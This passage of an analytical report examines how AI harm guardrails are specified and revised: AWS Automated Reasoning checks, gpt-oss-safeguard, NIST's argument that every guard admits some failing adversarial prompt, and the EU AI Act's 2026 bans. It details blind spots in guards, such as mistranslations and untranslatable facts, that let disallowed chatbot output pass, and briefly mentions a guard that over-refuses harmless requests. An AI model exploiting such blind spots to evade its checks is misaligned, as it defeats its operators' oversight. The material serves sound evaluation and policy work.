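if not seriousDistressLikely, then adviceAllowed.

With only the first rule, the solver could prove that advice was forbidden but never that it was allowed, as with the open definition of harm in the ontology example. The service checks factual claims, so the home would submit the chatbot's draft with the claim that its rules allow the advice. The verdict would depend on what the translation recorded about distress.

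| Translation | Verdict on "the rules allow this advice" |
|---|---|
| Serious distress is unlikely | Valid |
| Serious distress is likely | Invalid |
| Nothing about distress | Satisfiable (it could be true or false) |
| The translating models disagree | Ambiguous |

The draft advises the daughter to tell the truth and doesn't mention how her father will react, so a faithful translation leaves the variable unset. The verdict is then "satisfiable", and the service gives one scenario in which the advice is allowed and another in which it isn't. AWS suggests that the application then ask the user for clarification. The daughter might answer that the last time she told her father the truth, he slept badly for ten nights but didn't need treatment. The advice is then allowed under the home's old definition and forbidden under the new one.

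Before using the policy, the home can write tests, each with a question, an answer and the expected verdict. It can also review scenarios that the service generates from the rules. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service reports its findings but doesn't block anything, so the home's own software would have to act on them.

Once satisfied, the home saves a numbered version that nobody can alter and keeps editing a separate draft. A "valid" verdict lists the rules that support it and the version they came from, so a regulator could check which definition of distress applied. A certificate that contained only the word "Harmed" would make this impossible. However, if AWS replaced one of the translating models, the new model might translate the same reply differently, even under the same numbered version. An operator that runs gpt-oss-safeguard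 on its own computers can avoid this by keeping the same copy of the model.

### Where the disagreement about distress ends up

The home could put its definition of serious distress in the description of the variable seriousDistressLikely. AWS considers descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation, because the language models use them to match a conversation to the variables. To widen the definition, the home would edit the description and leave both rules alone, so the solver would apply the same two formulas as before. The relatives' complaint would depend on how language models interpret that description, as it does with gpt-oss-safeguard.

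The home could instead split the term into treatmentLikely, which is true or false, and nightsDisturbed, a whole number:

if treatmentLikely or nightsDisturbed ≥ 7, then not adviceAllowed.

A matching rule would allow all other advice. Relatives could now see the threshold, and a proposal to lower it from seven nights to three would change one digit. A solver could also prove that the home's revision only widened the ban, because

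treatmentLikely implies (treatmentLikely or nightsDisturbed ≥ 7).

Every translated case that the old rule forbade would therefore remain forbidden. The model that reads the policy can't offer this assurance.

The proof covers only the rules, but the same edit can also affect the translation, so a revision that is safe in logic could still weaken the guard. AWS warns that overlapping variables can cause translation errors. After the home adds nightsDisturbed, the translating models might render a resident's panic attack as one disturbed night and record that treatment is unlikely. The solver would then allow advice that the old version had forbidden.

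Someone also has to supply the number of nights a widower will lie awake. AWS advises against policies that require the translation step to calculate or interpret a value, and few conversations include such a forecast. If a nurse or another model estimates the number, a relative who disagrees has to challenge the estimate, because the visible threshold alone doesn't settle the case.

| Design | Where the definition is | What remains open to interpretation |
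|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | In the policy text | Every phrase in the text |
| Logic with one variable | In the variable's description | Every phrase in the description |
| Logic with separate variables | In the rule | Whether treatment is likely, and for how many nights sleep will suffer |

Translation into logic can also expose conflicts within a policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes an airline's refund policy that first denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. A later section made an exception for passengers the airline had refused to let board. The first translation didn't link the exception to the original rule, so the two rules contradicted each other. When somebody asked about such a passenger, the solver returned "impossible" and identified both rules. A language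 model reading the same document might have followed one rule without mentioning the other.

The airline's policy also offered a possible refund for a five-hour delay but did not make clear whether passengers who had travelled anyway were eligible. No solver could settle that question, and An and colleagues concluded that a person had to decide.

### Amazon's own accuracy figures

Nearly all the researchers who evaluated the service work for AWS, and there appears to be no published independent test. An and colleagues began with human-written answers to questions about 59 documents. They made some answers wrong through mechanical changes, such as removing a condition or reversing a claim. This gave 377 correct answers and 186 that the guard should not approve. Each method judged every answer three times, making 1,689 decisions. Nobody corrected the translated policies by hand.

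Their main measure is "soundness":

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

A guard that never approved anything would score 100 per cent on this measure. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards caution, so they also report recall, the share of correct answers that the guard approved. They compared the service with language models that read the source document and judged the answer directly, which is close to how gpt-oss-safeguard works.

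| Method | Soundness | Correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations that must agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three language model judges that must agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| One language model judge with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |

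The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is the most useful one for somebody who has just received an approved answer. The strictest version of the service was wrong in about one approval in 18, compared with one in 13 or 14 for the judges. Most of the difference in soundness comes from how rarely the service approves anything.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. In An and colleagues' test, accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4 per cent. They defend this by arguing that in banking or health care a wrong approval does more damage than an unnecessary referral to a human. A chatbot can also use the solver's feedback to revise a rejected answer. On policies from real businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of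 answers the service classified as valid from 9 to 46 per cent.

Human correction of the policy seems to help a lot. For the airline's refund policy, several hours of work raised the share of correct answers approved from 25 to 45.5 per cent and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. But this test had only 62 items, and the researchers held back only about a third of them during the corrections.

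Greater accuracy also takes more time. The service uses several models to translate each answer, so a check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. *LPG* recorded about a quarter of a second for the 4-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard.

### What a verdict of "valid" guarantees

Write M for the policy's rules, P for the facts that the translation extracts from a conversation, and C for the claim. The verdict "valid" means that

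M and P together imply C.

The solver therefore rules out mistakes in reasoning from M and P to C, which are common when rules interact. In an example from An and colleagues, a park's admission price depends on a discount for older visitors, a processing fee, credits that visitors can buy cheaply, and tax. A chatbot told a visitor that $35.40 wasn't enough, and two versions of Anthropic's language model Claude accepted this answer. The solver found a combination of credits and cash that brings the total to $35.34.

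The guarantee applies only after the translation. AWS acknowledges that the translation may contain errors, and measures confidence by how many of the three models produce equivalent versions. Comparing versions helps catch random errors, but the models can all make the same mistake. If all three translate "he'll be upset for a while" as meaning that serious distress is unlikely, the confidence score is 1.0 and the solver approves the advice.

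A verdict also covers only the parts of a conversation that the variables can express. AWS gives the example of a pupil who claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The service might return "valid" if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The service can list the parts it couldn't translate, so the operator, unlike the lunch trolley's designers, may at least get a warning.

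A faulty translation can go unnoticed because it often gives the right verdict. Suppose the home forbids advice that will disturb sleep for at least seven nights, but the translated rule forbids it only for more than seven. The verdicts for three nights and for ten are correct, and only a case with exactly seven reveals the mistake. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a learned checker, presented in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), that looks for such mistranslations.

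In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose translating a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then using a formal tool to compare the two logical versions. They tested the method on two Texas legal codes. Agreement is evidence that the translation kept the meaning. But the versions could also agree because a model consistently turns "serious distress" into "distress that needs treatment" and back, and the relatives might mean something else by "serious distress".

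Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that a reader can be left with a false belief even when the translation and the verdict are correct. Suppose a shop never accepts returns of opened food, and its chatbot tells a customer that she can't return opened food on a Sunday. The claim follows from the policy, but she will probably conclude that she can return it on Monday. Chan and colleagues suggest using language models to check a solver's conclusions for misleading implications, since the models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

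Several designs combine the two approaches, though their labels do not always make this clear. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that some guards intended to be deterministic still use language models to write the rules or apply them. *PL-Guard* (2026) explicitly divides the work between a model, which estimates the probability that each term in a policy applies, and a logic program, which combines the estimates. On a standard test, this guard allowed far fewer unsafe replies than a language model judge, but it refused more harmless requests. A care home that used it could see that the model had put the probability of serious distress at, say, 0.6. A relative would then know which number to dispute, but not how the model arrived at it.

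### NIST's case for continual updating

Both designs let an operator revise a guard quickly. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) argues mathematically that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, which suggests that operators will have to keep revising their guards. NIST, the US standards agency where he works, publicised the result in June 2026.

The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931. Gödel showed that if a consistent system of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic, and a mechanical procedure can list the axioms, then there are statements the system can neither prove nor refute. Adding one of these statements as an axiom produces a larger system with the same limitation. In Vassilev's version, guardrails take the place of the axioms, there is always some prompt they fail to handle, and patching the guard against that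 prompt leaves others.

The claim is that such prompts exist, and it doesn't establish how many there are or how hard they are to find. Vassilev thinks developers can make the search too expensive for most attackers. He recommends that they employ teams to look for failures before attackers do, update guards continuously, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when a guard fails.

On this view, a fixed specification can still be useful. Vassilev's argument is about systems that take human language as input, where people can express the same intention in endless ways. The theorems about aircraft staying well clear concern positions and velocities, and they hold for all the values they cover. The workshop's ventilation controller could likewise have a valid certificate for its exposure threshold. But if a language model decides whether a predicate applies, or translates a conversation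 for a solver, that step seems open to Vassilev's argument, and a proof about the rules would not protect it.

A specification can also stay fixed while the guard that applies it changes. The care home could keep its definition of serious distress for a year and update the guard every week. Each update would make earlier test scores less reliable, so the home would also have to keep retesting.

Continual updating in this sense doesn't keep a definition of harm up to date. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), defines alignment as processing acceptable prompts and blocking undesirable ones, which assumes somebody has already decided which are which. If the definition of harm sets the threshold at seven nights of disturbed sleep, a team looking for failures would report that the chatbot had given advice likely to cause that, but would have no reason to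 report that six nights should count too.

Security updates can change a definition by accident. Suppose an engineer strengthens the home's guard by adding examples to the policy, including one that labels a resident's eight nights of bad sleep as safe. The definition's wording hasn't changed, but the model may now treat eight nights as acceptable. The home could catch some of these changes by agreeing on a set of cases with relatives and rejecting any security update that alters the verdict on one of them. Those verdicts would then change only when the home revised the definition.

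## Amending the lists of banned and high-risk uses in the EU AI Act

The care home can rewrite its definition of serious distress in an afternoon, but when the European Union added two categories to its list of banned AI practices in 2026, nearly nine months passed between the first formal drafts and the day the bans applied. The list is part of the AI Act, a 2024 law that imposes stricter rules on AI systems that pose greater risks. The Act binds both providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them.

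The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the amended Act. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but it doesn't define harm. Instead, two lists largely determine what counts as harm. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. Providers of high-risk systems must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before releasing them.

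### Who may change which list

The EU's treaties let Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, delegate power over the non-essential parts of a law to the Commission, the EU's executive. In the AI Act, Parliament and the Council gave the Commission power over the list of high-risk uses but kept power over the list of banned uses.

| | Banned practices (Article 5) | High-risk uses (Annex III) |
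|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Parliament and the Council, by new legislation | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| What they can add | Any practice they agree to ban | Uses in areas already listed, if at least as risky as uses on the list |
| What they can remove | Any ban | Uses that no longer pose significant risks, if overall protection doesn't fall |
| Regular review | Every year | Every year, with a review of the areas every four years |

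Article 112 requires the Commission to review both lists, but a review does not amend either one. To change the bans, the Commission has to propose legislation.

Article 7 limits changes to Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission could add a new kind of software for scheduling care workers' shifts, because that falls under employment. Adding companion chatbots for lonely adults would probably take new legislation, however much harm they did, because no listed area seems to cover them.

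Before adding a use, the Commission must consider 11 criteria, including whether people can opt out, how much power the deployer has over them, and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. The risk must be at least equal to that of the uses already listed. Suppose experts score risk from 0 to 10, the least risky use on the list scores 5, and any score above 2 is significant. A new use would then need a score of at least 5. If better software reduced a listed use from 6 to 3, that use would have to stay, although a new one with the same score couldn't join. (The Act doesn't specify whether a candidate must match the least risky use or a typical one.)

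The strict test for removal guards against the kind of narrowing that would tempt a company that wanted to look safer. In the lunch trolley example, such narrowing required no new proof. A similar safeguard covers the exemptions for systems that fall under Annex III but pose little risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The Commission may add an exemption if it has concrete and reliable evidence to support it, and must delete one if it has such evidence that the deletion is needed for protection.

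After the Commission adopts a change, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. They can reject the change but can't rewrite it. They can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, though this leaves earlier changes in force.

The Commission may not be able to use this power yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the article takes effect only on 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, because legislators postponed the part of the Act that contains it. The Commission's five-year mandate started in August 2024, so if Parliament or the Council opposed renewing it, the Commission would have only 20 months to use the power.

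### How two new bans reached Article 5

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending law, introduced both the postponement and the new bans. The two bans cover AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, summarising a Politico report, traces the first ban to international outrage over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok briefly let users make sexualised pictures of real people, including one of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The article credits Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, with initiating the ban. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) names another Green member, Sergey Lagodinsky, as one of the ban's architects. He thought the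 Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem through the platforms, so he wanted to ban the technology behind it.

The Commission, not Parliament, formally proposes EU legislation, but Members of Parliament can amend a proposal already before them. The Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify the Act, didn't originally contain the bans. Parliament and the Council added them in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). If no suitable proposal had been under discussion, the bans' supporters would have had to persuade the Commission to make one.

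AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Parliament adopted the whole Omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, but the bans applied only from 2 December. Final approval came less than four months after the March drafts, and providers then had about five months to prepare.

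The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk category covering AI that serves as a "safety component" of certain products. The new text excludes software used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a care home's lift, the category would cover software that stops the doors closing on a resident, but normally not software that sends the empty car to the busiest floor. The limits on the Commission's power to narrow the high-risk list don't bind Parliament and the Council when they legislate.

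### What the new categories cover

The ban on intimate images applies to realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. In the explanatory part of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the EU list which parts count as intimate and exclude partly nude pictures that don't reveal them. The picture of Busch in a bikini, which helped provoke the outrage, therefore appears to fall outside the ban.

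People can disagree about where that boundary should be. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) reports that the researcher Silvia Semenzin asked how different cultures define intimacy. If someone used AI to remove a Muslim woman's headscarf from a photograph, she might find the result deeply intimate, but the ban wouldn't cover it. Semenzin also thinks whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, objects that requiring victims to be identifiable sets the threshold for protection too high.

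The ban on child sexual abuse material uses the definition in a 2011 EU directive. If legislators revised or replaced that directive, the scope of the ban could change without an edit to Article 5. Similarly, engineers can change what a formal specification covers by retraining the network it uses to recognise harm.

### What providers must recheck

Suppose a company launched a general image generator in 2025. It doesn't intend the software to produce intimate images, so under the ban it has to consider whether they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification. If they are, the generator needs reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent them, and the company must correct any misuse that it observes or that others report.

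The company may already have a test score for sexual content, but it can't use that score to answer this question. A benchmark might count lawful nude art as a violation and contain no information about consent. Two identical pictures can differ in legality because only one of the people shown consented, and a filter that examines only the picture can't tell them apart. A company whose product is designed to make intimate images of real people therefore needs a reliable way to obtain consent and prove it.

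The European Parliament and Council of the EU consider safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Their examples include training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. The state of the art will improve, so a filter that is adequate in December 2026 may be inadequate two years later, even if neither the filter nor the wording of the law has changed.

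To test safeguards against child sexual abuse material, a tester may have to try to produce something illegal. The Omnibus permits this where national law provides a defence, and the legislators give compliance testing as an example of a legitimate purpose.

Deployers have less to recheck, because they break the new bans only if they use a system for the purpose of producing the prohibited material. Someone who uses an image generator with weak safeguards to make birthday cards doesn't break the bans, even if it accidentally produces an intimate image.

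### Systems already on the market

Article 111 exempts some older systems from the rules for high-risk AI, but the exemption doesn't extend to banned practices.

| Category | Rules apply from | Systems already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | No exemption |
| The two new bans | 2 December 2026 | No exemption |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
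| High-risk AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |

High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

The exemption covers a whole model, including copies sold later. If a provider sells one copy of a recruitment program on 1 December 2027, it can sell 10,000 more over the next five years without a conformity assessment, as long as the design doesn't change and the program isn't intended for public authorities. A competitor that launches an identical program two days later has to meet all the requirements.

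This exemption spares providers from repeating work on products they designed before the rules applied, but it also gives them a reason to leave old designs unchanged. If the provider redesigned its program to treat older applicants more fairly, the change might be significant enough to end the exemption. A guardian AI that relied on proofs could not preserve its guarantee with a similar exemption, because allowing an old product to stay on sale provides no evidence that it meets the new requirements.

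The Act is less clear about uses the Commission adds later. The exemption depends on whether a system reached the market before 2 December 2027. If the Commission added shift-scheduling software in 2029, the exemption, read literally, would protect a program launched in 2026 but not one launched in 2028, even though neither was on the high-risk list at launch. Article 7 doesn't provide a transition period, so the Commission would presumably have to delay the start of the new rule.

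### When an approved system needs a new assessment

Article 43(4) requires a high-risk system that has already passed its conformity assessment to undergo a new one after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The purpose would change, for example, if the provider of the recruitment program started selling it for deciding whom to dismiss.

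The Act's definition of "substantial modification" concerns changes to the system. If the public came to see another of a program's effects as harmful, the program would not have changed, so there would be no substantial modification. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring providers to keep reviewing the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If doctors found that exam-monitoring software caused panic attacks in students, for example, the provider would have to treat this as a health risk without waiting for legislators to add "panic" to a list. The provider would need a new assessment if fixing the problem required an unplanned redesign that affected compliance.

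Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after its release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The provider of the recruitment program might plan to update it every month with data on new employees, while keeping the difference between its error rates for men and women below two percentage points. An update within that plan wouldn't require a new assessment.

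The US has a similar arrangement for medical devices. In December 2022, Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Under FDA guidance, the manufacturer of a device that uses AI should describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow a program that detects skin cancer to be retrained to work with other cameras, as long as it still finds 90 per cent of cancers. Unlike the EU's exception for systems that continue to learn, the US arrangement also covers software that changes only when the manufacturer updates it. But if doctors decided that unnecessary biopsies were a serious harm too, meeting the plan's 90 per cent requirement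 wouldn't show that the program kept them rare enough.

In both cases, the regulator or assessor accepts a plan intended to ensure that

for every planned version v, v meets R,

where R is a fixed set of requirements. The theorems about aircraft staying well clear work the other way round, because they hold for many definitions while the algorithm stays the same. To prepare for changes in both the system and the definition of harm, a provider would have to show that

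for every planned version v and every candidate definition r, v meets r.

Checking 12 monthly versions against three candidate definitions would take 36 checks instead of 12, unless one argument covered several at once. Neither the EU nor the US arrangement provides for this.

### Where affected people can press for a change

The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities about breaches of the new bans or go directly to court. The Commission's AI Office has an online complaint tool for the systems it supervises. Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

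The complaint system had gaps when the bans took effect. According to UA.News, Austria, Belgium and Croatia hadn't appointed the required regulators, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular websites in the EU for digitally undressing people were still accessible that day.

Changing the lists themselves is harder for affected people. If a companion chatbot distresses a care home resident without breaking any rule, she can't require the Commission to consider adding such chatbots to Annex III. The Commission would have to respond to a formal initiative signed by a million EU citizens, but it could decline to propose anything.

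Complaints can indirectly help add uses within the existing areas to the high-risk list. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider harm that has already occurred, and cites documented allegations submitted to national authorities as an example of evidence. A series of complaints about shift-scheduling software could therefore support listing it. The Act also instructs the AI Office to develop a "participative" method for reviewing both lists, but, as with ARIA's plans for public deliberation, taking part does not give people a right to a decision.

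People can also try to influence how officials interpret the bans. The Commission published draft guidelines and invited comments until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the bans took effect. Semenzin could use the consultation to argue for a broader understanding of intimacy, but guidelines can't change the wording of Article 5.

### Courts and proof checkers

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding either. When the Commission issued guidance on the original bans, an official quoted in Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) explained that the Court of Justice of the European Union would give the authoritative interpretation. Legislators can therefore use open-ended terms, such as "realistic" or "significant harm", and leave hard cases for later.

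Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts to obtain intimate images from the company's generator, and five succeed. The Act doesn't specify whether safeguards with a failure rate of 0.05 per cent are adequate. A court could hear evidence about what competing products achieve and decide the question in 2029. Until then, the ban would be in force and the company could keep selling its generator, at some legal risk.

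A proof checker can't verify that the safeguards are "adequate" until somebody defines the word. If engineers set the limit at one success in 1,000 attempts and prove that the generator stays below it, the checker can accept the proof. If the court later sets the limit at one in 10,000, the theorem is still true, but it no longer shows that the company complies with the law.

The court's ruling can also apply to the past, because the Court of Justice normally treats its interpretation as what the rule has meant since the rule took effect. The company might therefore learn in 2029 that its generator had been illegal since December 2026. With a proof, the company would have known in advance exactly which limit its generator met, but not whether a court would accept that limit.

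Some disputes would be about the scope of the ban rather than a number. The Act defines "placing on the market" as the first time a provider makes a system available in the EU. The company did that in 2025, so its lawyers might argue that a ban on placing such systems on the market came too late to apply to its generator. The duty to correct reported misuse counts against that argument, since it concerns what happens after launch. A judge could decide by weighing the wording against the purpose of the ban, but a checker would need a rule that already settled the point.

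Designers can copy part of the legal arrangement by having a guardian AI refer unclear cases to people, as operators can when Amazon's solver returns "satisfiable". The proof would then cover only the cases that the written definition settles. If the guardian had to act within a second, it would also need a default for the unclear cases, such as blocking the action until a person decided.
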